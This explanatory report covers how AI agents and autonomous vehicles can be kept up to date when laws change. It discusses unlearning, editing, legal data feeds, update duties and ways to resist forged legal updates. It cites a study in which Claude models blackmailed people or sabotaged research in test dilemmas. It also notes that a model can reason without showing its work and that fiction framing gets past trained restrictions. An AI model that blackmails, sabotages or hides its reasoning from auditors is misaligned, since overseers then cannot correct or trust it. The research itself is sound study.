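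With 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, 70.7% of Llama's responses complied with the new policy after TRACE, compared with 52.2% after a simpler method that also used the stronger model's judgments. Without TRACE's sorting step, the compliance rate was 58.1%. Without the retain loss, it was 71.5%, but Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.2 to 64.1.

Almost three in ten responses still broke the new policy. An automated judge scored the responses, so the results would not reveal any errors it shares with the judge that sorted the pairs. The new behavior was also easier to circumvent, since users who put a forbidden request inside a fictional story succeeded 27.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% after full retraining. These results are promising for a cheap first correction, but too weak for a legal duty that must be met every time.

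TRACE also requires the original preference pairs, which usually only the model's developer has. V's property manager could not use it on a commercial model.

### Fitting new rules without losing old behavior

TRACE is an example of continual alignment, which means updating a model's trained behavior repeatedly as policies change. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Beyond Static Models*, give a general objective:

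```
L  =  L_pref(t)  +  λ · R(π, π_earlier)  −  γ · M_earlier
```

The first term measures how badly the model fits the preferences of the current period t. R measures how far the model's behavior π has moved from behavior that developers approved earlier. M is an optional reward for using stored records of past preferences. λ and γ weight the last two terms. In TRACE, the invert and punish losses correspond to the first term and the retain loss to the second.

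When a law is amended, no single value of λ is right for every case. If λ is high, the model may keep rejecting M's email of February 2025, and if it is low, the model may start accepting emails from December 2024. The developer would have to apply R only to questions that the old rule still governs, and doing so again requires dates in the training data.

Chen and colleagues distinguish forgetting, where approved behavior degrades, from conflict, where two norms in force are incompatible. They find that most methods address only forgetting and that no dedicated benchmark tests conflicting norms. An amendment is easier to handle than many value conflicts because the law usually specifies which rule applies on which date.

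Forgetting, where new training worsens a model's performance on earlier tasks, can be severe on its own. Chen and colleagues compared training methods on T5-Large, an older Google model, using a series of general language tasks. When they trained the same small set of added weights on one task after another, performance on earlier tasks fell an average of 40 points from its peak. With a method that kept the updates for different tasks separate, the average drop was 9 points.

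### Learning the law period by period

In *ChronosLex*, Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) trained legal models in chronological order, starting each period's training from the weights learned in the previous one. The models labelled UK and EU legislation by topic and identified which human rights articles were at issue in European cases. Chronological training improved results for later documents on three of six datasets, but on the others the models fitted recent data too closely.

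Several remedies helped, including mixing in stored examples from earlier periods, penalizing changes to weights that mattered for older data, and freezing the original weights while training small additions. The tests covered only the period after the training data, because Santosh and colleagues saw little practical need for performance on past data. That is reasonable for sorting new documents by topic, but a system that advises on the motorist's blood sample from 2017 needs to perform well on past data too.

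In *LexTempus*, Santosh and Vuong (2025) went further in preserving what a model had learned. They froze GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, and trained an adapter (a small set of extra weights) on court judgments in date order. When new judgments became unusually hard to predict, the software froze the current adapter and started another from a copy of it. The data included 29,856 EU judgments from 1952 to 2022 and 15,729 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

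For each new text, LexTempus blends the adapters by how similar the text is to the material each was trained on. If the text's distances to two adapters are 1 and 3, the adapters get weights of 75% and 25%. The method predicted judgments better than the alternatives in the paper, but it has the same weakness as similarity search, because questions about emails from December 2024 and February 2025 would get nearly the same blend. A one-word amendment also might not make the text surprising enough to trigger a new adapter.

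Prior and colleagues add that ChronosLex and LexTempus can adapt only once new law appears in their training data. A model that learns from judgments can't adapt to the new section 574b until the first case on it is decided, which might take a long time.

Dates can also control which weights a model uses. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. When a question has a date, the software excludes every model whose slice ends after that date and blends the rest. In the motorist's case, the answer to a question dated March 2017 would draw only on text from 2013 to 2016, when the police still needed a judge's order. But for a question dated July 2018, the software would also exclude the 2017–2018 slice, the first that could contain the new rule in force. Older models also stay in the blend for later questions, so the method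 is better at keeping later law out of answers about earlier dates than at removing outdated law.

### Editing a single fact

Knowledge editing changes selected facts in a model without a full round of training. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes two well-known methods. ROME treats part of the network as a memory that links subjects to facts, and rewrites one link. MEMIT spreads many such changes over several layers. ROME's change to a table of weights W has a simple form:

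```
W_new  =  W  +  u · vᵀ
```

Roughly, v determines which subject triggers the change, and u carries the new fact.

*GeoEdit* (2025) lists the usual requirements for an edit. It has to produce the new answer (reliability), work for rephrased questions (generality) and leave unrelated answers alone (locality). For section 574b, a test would need two more:

| Requirement | Question | Correct answer after the edit |
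|---|---|---|
| Reliability | What form does a tenant's hardship objection need today? | Text form |
| Generality | Can my tenant object by email? | Yes |
| Locality | Can I end the tenancy by email? | No, section 568 requires writing |
| Consequences | What should my notice say about the form of an objection? | That text form is enough |
| Old law | Was an emailed objection of December 20, 2024 valid? | No |

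Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) report in *K-Edit* that existing editing methods can make a model recall thousands of edited facts but do not update related information. Their method looks up the changed fact in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and generates further edits for the facts connected to it. This significantly improved answers to questions that combine several facts. For law, links between provisions could serve the same purpose, if someone has recorded them. Edits also become less reliable when users ask natural questions, when the model answers at length, and as edits accumulate, according to research cited in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*.

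The last row is the harder problem for law. *GeoEdit* illustrates editing with the question "Who is the President of the US?", where the new answer, Donald Trump, should replace the old one, Joe Biden. A question about December 2024 is closely related to the amendment but still needs the old answer. The locality test does not cover this case because it uses unrelated questions.

No published study appears to have tested editing a model after a statute was amended. The closest work is *AUTOLAW* (2025), which applies editing to legal compliance by pairing scenarios with expected answers. Until someone tests edits on both old and new facts, editing is a poor way to keep an agent's knowledge of the law current.

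### Training in rules or a habit of checking

Statutes change so often that developers would have a great deal to edit even with a perfect editing method. A developer could instead train the model in a general habit of finding out when the decisive event happened, looking up the law for that date, and following it even if it contradicts what the model remembers.

The best evidence that such a disposition could carry over to new situations comes from ethics, not law. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's models sometimes blackmailed someone or sabotaged research. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved. Amounts of data are in tokens, the word fragments that models process:

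| Training examples | Amount of data | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

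The advice examples were the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that was closer to the test, and the resulting model did best on a broader audit of misbehavior. The quality of the advice also mattered, since misbehavior was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude.

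By analogy, a developer should train V's agent on examples that explain why the date of the objection decides whether an email is valid, rather than on a thousand examples in which it is. The examples should include cases in which the older rule applies. But a model cannot work out from principles that section 574b changed on January 1, 2025, so even a well-trained one needs a source of current law.

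Kutasov and colleagues taught models the content of Anthropic's principles through either ordinary documents or chats with the same information. The models trained on documents recalled the content better and fabricated less. Developers who want to add legal knowledge to a model's weights might therefore do better to train it on new statutes and commentary than on questions and answers, though the study did not test legal material.

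However, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behavior only in narrow contexts. A developer therefore can't assume that a habit of checking tenancy law will extend to tax law. The May result doesn't contradict Lindsey's account, since it came from carefully chosen data and a limited set of tests.

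Fan and colleagues trained a search agent to put dates in its searches, but this is a modest legal example because most of the agent's questions stated the year. A harder test would be to train a model on amendments in some areas of law and then give it invented amendments in others. Some of the test cases should date from before the change, because otherwise a model that has only learned to prefer new text would pass.

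On this evidence, it makes sense to train the habit of checking the current rules and a few stable prohibitions into the weights, and to store rules that change outside them. Training should also remove old refusals and habits that contradict current law.

### Comparing weights, supplied text and programs

The table compares the places where a developer can make a legal change:

| | Model weights | Supplied text | Separate program |
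|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Needs new data, training and broad retesting | Fast once the new wording is available | Fast for an amount, slow for a restructured regime |
| Reversibility | Earlier weights can be restored, but later changes are lost with them | One entry can be corrected | One rule can be corrected |
| Old law | Training may overwrite it or mix it with new law | Safe if the database keeps every version | Safe if the code keeps dated rules |
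| Audit | Mainly through tests of behavior | Shows what the model received | Shows each step from the recorded facts |

Training can be quick. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents reduce problems such as deception in a smaller model, using training runs that took about 30 minutes on one GPU. Preparing the examples and checking for side effects take longer, and a changed model may need fresh approval. The EU's Digital Omnibus entered into force three days after publication, which is enough time to add its text to a database but very little time to retrain and test a model.

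Restoring a saved copy of the weights reverses a change exactly, but it also discards every later update. If a court annulled one of ten amendments trained into a model, the developer would have to restore the older copy and train the other nine again. Training the current model to return to an earlier policy is less exact. When the TRACE preprint tried this, agreement with the target policy reached only 70.2%. The preprint is inconsistent about which policy was the target, but the match was not close in either case.

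A rule is easiest to audit when it is written as a program, although someone still has to check the facts that a model extracted for it. When the agent is given the rule as text, a log can show which version it received but not whether it used that version. The model's written reasoning may not show this either, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When the rule is in the model's weights, there is no log entry for it. An auditor can ask the model about emails from before and after January 1, 2025, but correct answers are little evidence of how it will handle the next amendment.

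## Getting a change into fielded systems by its effective date

An updated database, program or set of weights helps only once it is running in the systems people use. California requires makers of self-driving cars to certify, before offering the cars to the public, that they will make software updates available by the effective date of any change in the Vehicle Code or local ordinances that affects how the cars drive. This requirement is in section 228.08(a)(12) of the rules of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), as printed in its *Order to Adopt*.

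The state approved the rules on April 28, 2026, and some took effect immediately (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The emergency response provisions took effect on July 1 (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*). The update duty has no separate, later start date, so it appears to have applied since April.

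Earlier rules already required manufacturers to make updates available. The 2026 version adds that a car owned or leased by someone other than the manufacturer may not drive itself on public roads until it has every available update that the manufacturer has validated and released. The manufacturer must also tell the owner or lessee that an update exists and how to get it.

The deadline for an update is the date the law takes effect, even if fines start later. Since January 1, 2024, California has prohibited drivers from stopping within 20 feet of the approach to a crosswalk, even at an unmarked curb. During 2024, police could generally give only warnings at unmarked curbs. A self-driving car that picked up a passenger at one of these curbs in March 2024 still broke the law, so an update timed to the start of fines would have been a year late.

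The lock also affects how manufacturers must write updates. If a manufacturer releases an update on December 10 for a law that starts on January 1, privately owned cars must install it before they drive themselves again. The update must therefore contain both the old and new rules and switch between them on January 1. Switching three weeks early would do little harm for a parking ban but would be dangerous for some other changes.

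The lock covers only updates that have been released. If a manufacturer is late and hasn't released one, this provision doesn't stop its cars. But the manufacturer has then failed to do what it certified, and the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit.

Some deadlines are nearly impossible to meet. Most new California statutes take effect on January 1 of the following year, but the legislature can make urgent ones effective immediately. Read literally, the duty then requires an update on the day the governor signs the bill, so the manufacturer would have to prepare the update from the bill's text before it became law. Local ordinances are harder to track, since California has 58 counties and more than 480 cities, and section 228.08 leaves it to the manufacturer to find out what they have changed.

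### Publishing traffic rules as data

Britain is trying to make such changes easier to find. Its local authorities set speed limits, parking restrictions and one-way streets through traffic regulation orders, which are usually paper documents. Swindon Borough Council's *Traffic Regulation Orders* describes the traditional procedure, in which the council advertises the order in the local press, displays the sealed copy for six weeks and enforces the restriction from its operational date.

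A digital traffic regulation order, or D-TRO, contains the same information in a standard machine-readable format. Authorities send these records to a central service, and anyone can use the data free of charge, according to the government's guidance page *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025). A D-TRO is an extract from the legal order, not a legal document, so if a council enters a 20 mph speed limit as 30, the legal limit is still 20.

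Department for Transport's *A Tour of the Data Model* explains the format. In simplified form, the record for an invented speed limit might look like this:

```
troName               Mill Lane (20 mph Speed Limit) Order 2027
madeDate              February 1, 2027
comingIntoForceDate   March 1, 2027
actionType            new
regulation            maximum speed limit, 20 mph
```

The rule's valid time starts on the date it comes into force. The record time comes from separate data on when the authority published the record. A car maker that downloads this record in February can therefore load the new limit early and apply it from March 1.

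The action type shows whether a change is an amendment or an error fix, which matters for past trips. If the council lowers the speed limit from 30 to 20, the new limit applies only to later trips. If it corrects a record that wrongly gave 30, the limit was 20 all along, and cars that relied on the record may have been speeding for weeks.

The data still needs some interpretation. One permitted value is "nationalSpeedLimit", which means different speeds on different classes of road, so the user of the data must identify the road's class. Authorities can also enter a type of regulation that isn't on the standard list, and a car's software may be unable to act on it.

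Authorities do not yet have to take part. Section 93 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets ministers require them to supply this information in England and Wales, and the regulations must specify what information they send, where and when. The government consulted on draft regulations in January 2025 (Moran, 2025, *Consultation on draft regulations for digital traffic orders*). The project entered public beta that October (Huseyin, 2025, *Digital TRO project enters 'beta phase'*).

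On September 29, 2026, the final regulations were still waiting for a vote in Parliament, according to AppyWay's *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*. Councils will then have about 12 weeks before new orders must be in the digital format. Section 93 of the 2024 act only gives ministers the power to require digital orders, so AppyWay, which sells software for this purpose, overstates the law when it says the act already requires them.

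California has a much faster channel for emergencies. Local emergency officials can send manufacturers a message that closes an area to self-driving cars, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. This speed depends on earlier preparation. When an official first asks to use the system, the manufacturer has 30 business days to supply everything needed to send and receive the messages. Ordinary legislation has no agreed message format, so most of the delay comes before anyone can send an update.

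### From new law to installed update

The same steps apply to a car, a tax program and V's property agent:

| Step | Who has to do it | Where delay arises |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the change | The vendor's legal staff | Databases lag. UK editors typically take four to eight weeks to record an amendment |
| Interpret it | A lawyer | Unclear wording and transitional rules |
| Encode or supply it | Programmers or database maintainers | Changes that restructure a whole regime |
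| Test it | Developers, with a lawyer to confirm the right results | Old cases that need checking again |
| Release it | The vendor, and a regulator if the change needs approval | The California DMV's first two checks can take about 12 weeks |
| Confirm installation | The vendor, with the owner's help | Offline devices and owners who postpone updates |

Vendors had 64 days from publication in the gazette to complete the whole chain for section 574b. If the vendor of V's agent had learned of the amendment from a database that was eight weeks behind, it would have had eight days left for everything else. The Digital Omnibus allowed only three days in all. Nobody appears to have published measured times for the full chain in a deployed AI agent, so a vendor has to estimate them from its own past updates.

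Working from draft rules gains time but carries some risk. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that manufacturers could read the first draft of the new rules in April 2025, a year before their adoption. But the draft's provisions on emergency messages went beyond the statute, and the DMV later cut them back to match it. A manufacturer that had followed the first draft might have had to change its software. It makes sense to start early, provided the developer compares the result with the final text before releasing it.

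Frequent updates can also confuse the people who work with a system. The DMV first proposed that manufacturers revise their instructions for police and firefighters every quarter. Manufacturers objected that responders might not know which changes were in effect, and the final rules require a review once a year.

A vendor can confirm installation more easily when the software runs on its own servers. One update to V's agent reaches every landlord who uses it, whereas a car maker has to check each car. But documents that users supply, such as a notice V saved last year, can still contain the old rule, so the vendor needs to check those too.

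California holds the manufacturer responsible for the result, whichever step failed. In 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi made an illegal U-turn in front of police officers in San Bruno. The officers could not issue a ticket because traffic citations had to go to a licensed driver. Since July 1, 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The DMV then investigates and decides what the manufacturer must fix (Los Angeles Times, *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*). The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

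These notices can reveal a missed legal change, but only after a car has broken the law. Most AI agents have no equivalent notices. If V's agent rejects M's email, M's dispute is with V, and V has to work out whether the vendor was late, the database was wrong or the model failed to apply the text.

### A chatbot that was wrong from the start

Some deployed systems misstate the law even when no update is overdue. In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about the city's rules. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had wrongly said restaurants could refuse cash and landlords did not have to accept tenants with housing vouchers.

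Both answers were wrong from the day the chatbot opened, so no change after launch explains them. The city had banned most landlords from rejecting voucher holders since 2008 and had required shops and restaurants to accept cash since November 2020. The answer on cash would have been right before that requirement, so old source material may have contributed to the mistake.

Another answer may really have been outdated. The Associated Press reported in early April 2024 that the chatbot said businesses could put their trash out in black bags. The city had extended its bin requirement to all businesses on March 1, so the answer would have been correct for many of them in February.

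The two kinds of error need different checks. Testing the chatbot on a few dozen questions about existing rules could have caught the wrong answer about cash before launch. Someone could have caught the wrong answer about trash only by adding a test question when the city announced the new requirement and running it again on March 1. The city kept the chatbot online with a warning that it could be wrong, so business owners had to check the answers themselves.

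### When the update itself needs approval

Updating a system to comply with a new law can also make it different from the system a regulator approved. If the regulator has to review the update before release, the developer may have to choose between breaking the new law and releasing an unapproved change.

California mostly avoids this conflict by listing the changes that need approval. These include driving in new areas or on new types of road, raising the maximum speed by more than 15 mph, and changing the days or hours of operation. An update for an ordinary change in traffic rules is not on the list, so the manufacturer can release it without waiting for approval.

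Approval is slow when it is required. The DMV has 30 business days to tell the manufacturer whether an application is complete, and another 30 to return a complete but deficient one for correction. The manufacturer of a normal passenger car must also have driven at least 25,000 test miles. While drafting the rules, the DMV removed one item from a similar list of changes that need approval in driverless testing, because requiring approval "may unduly delay" changes that help first responders.

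A conflict is still possible in principle. Suppose a new statute banned driverless cars between 2 and 5 a.m. The list, read literally, covers cutting hours as well as extending them, so the manufacturer would need approval to change the hours on its permit. In practice, it could keep its cars parked during those hours while the application was pending.

The EU's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, both let developers plan some changes in advance. The FDA calls its version a predetermined change control plan. The two schemes compare as follows:

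| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA, medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a new review | A "substantial modification": an unplanned change that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose | For most devices, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use |
| What avoids it | The provider planned the change in its initial assessment | The change follows a plan that the FDA has authorized |
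| Who assesses the plan | Often the provider itself, but an outside body for some systems | The FDA |

An FDA plan describes the specific modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. A promise to "comply with future law" would be too vague, because the FDA expects modifications that the manufacturer can test against stated criteria.

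A developer can often predict what kind of change a legal update will require without knowing the specifics. For example, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the AI Act, and a new law might ban it from using graduation years because they reveal applicants' ages. The provider could have planned for this by stating in its first assessment that it will remove any input the law prohibits, repeat its accuracy and bias tests, and release the new version only if the results stay within set limits.

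It is uncertain whether such a plan would be specific enough in the EU. The act's definition of a substantial modification excludes planned changes in general, but its more detailed exemption is for systems that continue to learn after release. The main duties for job-ranking software don't apply yet, so there is little practice to go by. The provider would usually carry out any new assessment of such software itself, which takes work but doesn't involve waiting for an authority.

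A planned change is easier to justify when it alters only a small part of the system, so a reviewer would have much less to check after a new entry in V's database than after retraining.

### Tasks that straddle the effective date

Even when an update arrives on time, an agent may be in the middle of a task. Suppose V's agent starts a termination notice on December 28, 2024 and the letter reaches M on January 3, 2025. The notice has to explain what form an objection must take. On December 28, the law still requires a signed letter, but M can only object after receiving the notice, when text form is enough. The agent should therefore explain the new rule, even though it isn't yet in effect when the agent starts writing.

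The solution is to date each legal question separately. The notice must meet the notice rules in force when the notice takes effect, and its explanation must fit the period in which M can object.

Updates can also cause errors if they arrive while an agent is reasoning. If the database changes between two lookups, the agent could write a letter that combines a form requirement from the old version with a deadline from the new one. The software can prevent this by using the same record date for every lookup in a round of reasoning. Immediately before sending the letter, the agent should check for changes and repeat the whole round if any matter.

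A task already under way when the law changes has to follow the new law from then on, unless a transitional rule keeps the old law in force for it. If the speed limit on Mill Lane drops at midnight, a car that set off at 11:50 p.m. has to slow down at midnight. The relief act, by contrast, keeps the old law in force for maritime inquiries already under way. A software session that began on December 31 stays under the old law only if a transitional rule covers the act it is carrying out.

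### Models that nobody can update

California's lock works because a manufacturer can reach its cars or stop them from driving themselves. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't reach or disable the copies people have downloaded. It can release a new version and remove the old one from its website, but it can't confirm that anyone has switched. If people saved copies of an image model before the EU's ban on nonconsensual intimate images began to apply, those copies still work as they did.

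Fielded systems are easier to update when the rules that change are stored outside the model's weights. A company that runs a downloaded model for landlords can update its own tenancy database, even if the model's developer has gone out of business. The developer can help by stating the training cutoff and warning users not to rely on the model's memory for current law. Changing behavior trained into the weights still requires further training.

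Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A company that retrains a downloaded model inside its job-ranking software to follow a new law could become responsible for the whole system, including parts it did not build.

Developers could build an expiry date into their software, so that it refuses to answer legal questions once its legal information is too old. This would help ordinary users who have forgotten to update, but it would not stop someone who has the files and can remove the check. For a downloaded model, the law can realistically place the duty only on the person or company that uses it.

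Self-driving cars have a stronger safeguard. California requires manufacturers to tell buyers that they can use the self-driving feature only while the manufacturer holds a valid permit. If the DMV suspends the permit, the manufacturer must stop deploying the affected cars with the feature enabled until it has dealt with the problem, though owners can still manually drive cars that have a steering wheel.

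### Stop, ask or obey the stricter version

Some systems will reach an effective date without a confirmed update. Their developers need to decide beforehand what the system will do, and three common suggestions are that it should stop, ask a person, or obey whichever version is stricter. How well each works depends on the case:

| Situation | Stop | Ask | Obey the stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
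| A speed limit may have dropped from 30 to 20 mph | Safe only if the car can leave traffic | Too slow to do on every street | Works, since 20 mph is legal under both |
| M's agent must send an objection | Risks missing the deadline | Works if enough time remains | Works, since a hand-signed letter is valid under both |
| V's agent must answer M's emailed objection | Works for a short time | Works if the person knows the current law | Fails, since the stricter form rule would reject a valid objection |
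| Traffic switches from the left to the right side of the road | Works only if everyone stops | Works only if the answer comes before the car moves | Fails, since no side is legal under both |

Following the stricter version is safe only when the rule restricts the agent's own side. A signature requirement burdens M, so M's agent can meet it as a precaution. If V's agent insists on the same requirement, the agent hurts M's position and may lead V into a lawsuit that V will lose.

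Sweden made the switch in the last row at 5 a.m. on September 3, 1967. The new law required what the old one had forbidden, so switching early or late was dangerous. The government banned most traffic for several hours that night. The few vehicles still on the road had to stop at 4:50, move carefully to the other side and wait until 5:00. Stopping worked because the government had planned it and it applied to everyone, but a single self-driving car that stopped in its lane because it was unsure of the law would obstruct traffic.

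California's rules therefore require manufacturers to describe how a car will stop safely, for example by moving away from active lanes or continuing until it reaches a suitable place. Even a well-designed stop can break the law if an emergency official has closed the area, because self-driving cars already inside have to leave. A car that stops there may block the ambulance the official cleared the road for.

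Asking a person is the best fallback for most office work, where a delay of a few hours does little harm. The agent should include both versions of the rule in its question, along with the date that determines which one applies. Someone asked only "May I reject this objection?" may answer from memory and remember the old rule. The agent would do better to ask a lawyer whether section 574b still required a signature on February 20, 2025.

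Sometimes neither version of a law is clearly stricter. Before the German relief act shortened the retention period, a business had to keep a nine-year-old invoice. Now that the tax rule no longer requires this, data protection law may oblige the business to delete the personal data in it. An agent that does not know whether the change has taken effect should keep the invoice and ask, because the business can still delete it later but could not recover it after deletion.

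## Which legal changes an agent should accept

An agent that takes in legal updates automatically can also take in false ones. If V's agent accepted every report that section 574b had changed, anyone with its email address could change the rules it applies to V's flats. The agent needs a test for whether a change is valid. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart supplied the basis for one in *The Concept of Law* (1961).

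### Hart's rules about rules

Hart separated primary rules, which tell people what they must or must not do, from secondary rules, which are about other rules. EBSCO's *The Concept of Law by H. L. A. Hart* lists three kinds of secondary rule. A rule of recognition identifies which rules are law. Rules of change set out how to enact, modify or repeal rules. Rules of adjudication authorize particular people to decide whether someone has broken a rule. Pomona College's *Primary and secondary rules* gives the American example of the Constitution, which makes a bill law when Congress passes it and the President signs it.

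In a passage quoted in *In Defense of Hart*, Hart wrote that a rule of recognition provides an "authoritative mark". The mark depends on where a rule came from, so a foolish rule can have it and a sensible one can lack it. For an amendment to section 574b, the secondary rules lead to these questions:

```
Recognition    Does the Bundesgesetzblatt contain this text as a signed act?
Change         Did the Bundestag have the power to make this change,
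               and did it follow the procedure?
Adjudication   Has a court annulled or suspended the change, and for whom?
```

Most of the sources that an agent uses every day are copies or extracts without legal force. They are usually accurate and good enough for routine work, but when someone disputes a change, the agent has to go back to the official gazette.

### A forged notice and an operator's claim

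Suppose V's agent receives a PDF that looks like a page of the Bundesgesetzblatt. According to the PDF, a tenant's objection will need a handwritten signature from next month. A language model may be especially likely to accept this, because it matches the old rule. But a plausible rule may not be law, and a forger can copy the gazette's layout. The agent should look for the act in the gazette, using an address that its developer has stored, and ignore any link in the message. Whoever maintains the database should check the same way, because a forged entry there would reach every landlord who uses the product.

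The operator, the company that runs the agent for V, might instead claim in its instructions that tenants can no longer object by email. An operator can decide much about the agent's work, such as which letters it sends and when, but it can't amend the Civil Code. The claim could still be true, since the operator may have heard of an amendment before it was added to the database, so the agent should treat the claim as a reason to check.

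An agent can act on an unconfirmed claim that landlords must now give tenants more information, since an operator is usually free to do more than the law requires. It should wait for confirmation before acting on a claim that tenants have lost a right.

Sometimes an operator can change which rule applies. Hart's chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* describes rules that give people public or private powers to create or vary duties. Germany's relief act relied on such a private power when it let the parties to a commercial lease move to the new form rule early. An operator who says the parties agreed to this is reporting a fact about a contract, so the agent has to look for proof in the lease file rather than the gazette.

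### One judge's order and a disputed executive order

Suppose a US state requires landlords to register their flats, and a landlords' association persuades a federal judge to suspend the requirement while its lawsuit continues. The statute's wording stays the same, so an agent that watches only for amendments will miss the order. An agent that reads a headline about the blocked registry might wrongly stop registering flats for every landlord. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than needed to give complete relief to the people who sued. A landlord outside the association may therefore still have to register.

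The database entry for the statute needs to include the court, the people its order covers, the start date and any appeal. Members of the association also have reason to be careful, because a higher court can lift the order at short notice. If registration is cheap, their agents could prepare the forms anyway.

An executive order can be genuine and still be invalid. Suppose the US president orders an agency to stop paying a benefit that a statute requires it to pay. The agent can easily confirm that the president signed the order, but the dispute is about whether any rule of change gave the president this power. For Hart, a rule of recognition exists because officials use it, so it may not settle the dispute when the president, Congress and the courts disagree about what it permits.

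An agent that works for a recipient can prepare for either outcome, but one inside the agency must either pay or withhold payment. The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues ask, but don't settle, whether a statute would intrude on this authority if it required the use of agents that sometimes refuse to follow such an interpretation. Human officials face a similar problem. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though its extent is unclear.

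O'Keefe and colleagues cite a suggestion to train military AI systems to stay out of a genuinely ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to the human military. That may be wise in the military, but it would not be neutral at the benefits agency, because if the agent stops work until the dispute is over, the payments stop, as the order demanded. A better default there is to keep paying as the statute requires until a named official takes responsibility for stopping. That leaves the decision to someone who can be prosecuted or sued for unlawful acts, a threat that does not deter an AI agent.

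### The case for aligning agents to law

These tests matter only if the agent's developer wants it to obey valid law. Much AI alignment research aims at intent-alignment, in which an agent does what its principal (the person it works for) wants. This is not enough if the principal wants something criminal, so the usual addition is value-alignment, in which the developer also gives the agent ethical limits. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law should usually come first when an agent needs limits beyond its principal's wishes.

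Their main reason is legitimacy. AI developers are a small and unrepresentative group, and many people object when a product imposes its makers' values. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw white couples, which led to widespread complaints of political bias. In a republic, elected representatives approve statutes, and independent courts can review them.

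The law has sources that most people accept, such as constitutions, statutes, regulations and court decisions, while ethics has no comparable list. Courts can also settle disagreements about what a law means, but nobody has the authority to settle moral disagreements. An agent can keep up with changes in the law more easily because official gazettes and courts publish what has changed and when.

O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to do more than avoid penalties. They contrast the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only when the likely punishment makes it worthwhile, with someone who has what Hart called the internal point of view and accepts the rule as a standard for conduct. A developer can design an AI system to behave as if it had the second attitude, whether or not it can actually hold one.

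The difference is clear when a law takes effect before its penalties do. For a year, California gave only warnings for stopping at unmarked curbs near crosswalks. A self-driving car designed like the bad man would have kept stopping there during that year, while one designed to accept the rule would have changed its behavior on the first day.

The argument from legitimacy has a gap, because someone still has to choose which laws the agent must obey. O'Keefe and colleagues consider it much more important that an agent refrain from murder than from jaywalking, and they think requiring obedience to every law may be too burdensome. Someone also has to decide how strictly the agent obeys and whether it interprets a statute by its wording or its purpose. If developers make these choices alone, they regain some of the power the proposal was meant to take from them. A legislature could make the most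 important of these choices itself.

### The agent's judgment or a court's

After an agent accepts a change as valid, it still has to work out what the new rule means. It could interpret the legal sources itself, or it could predict what a court would decide and act on that prediction. O'Keefe and colleagues see problems with both approaches.

An agent that trusts its own judgment may reach a radically unorthodox conclusion. If many agents were ready to act on such conclusions, they could threaten the stability of the legal order. An agent may also find that the law gives no answer. Other people need a way to tell whether it honestly tried to read the law or found an excuse for what its principal wanted.

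Predicting how courts would rule ties the agent to a human authority, but some rules almost never reach a court, including many that bind the executive branch. The agent would also have to ignore some facts that affect outcomes. Hiding evidence or bribing a judge could make a favorable judgment more likely without making the conduct more legal. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the agent's task to an "Erie guess", in which a US federal court applies state law by predicting how the state's highest court would rule. The federal court clearly should not base its guess on a state judge's willingness to take bribes. One speaker at the 2025 workshop that O'Keefe and colleagues summarize argued that published judgments are also imperfect evidence, because they often leave out part of the reasoning behind the decision.

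Both methods are weakest just after a change. Suppose a tenant objected in January 2025 through a chat app that deletes messages after seven days. Text form requires a durable medium, and no court had yet applied the new section 574b. An agent that relied on its own judgment would have to decide whether seven days was long enough. V's agent and the tenant's agent might each choose the answer that helped its own side, and there would be no ruling to settle the question.

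Prediction would work better here than one might expect, because the Bundestag used a term that the Civil Code already defined and that other provisions use. Court decisions on those provisions could help. But older decisions on section 574b itself would concern the signature rule. A model that gave them too much weight might predict that the court would reject the message for lack of a signature, and the agent would then be applying outdated law.

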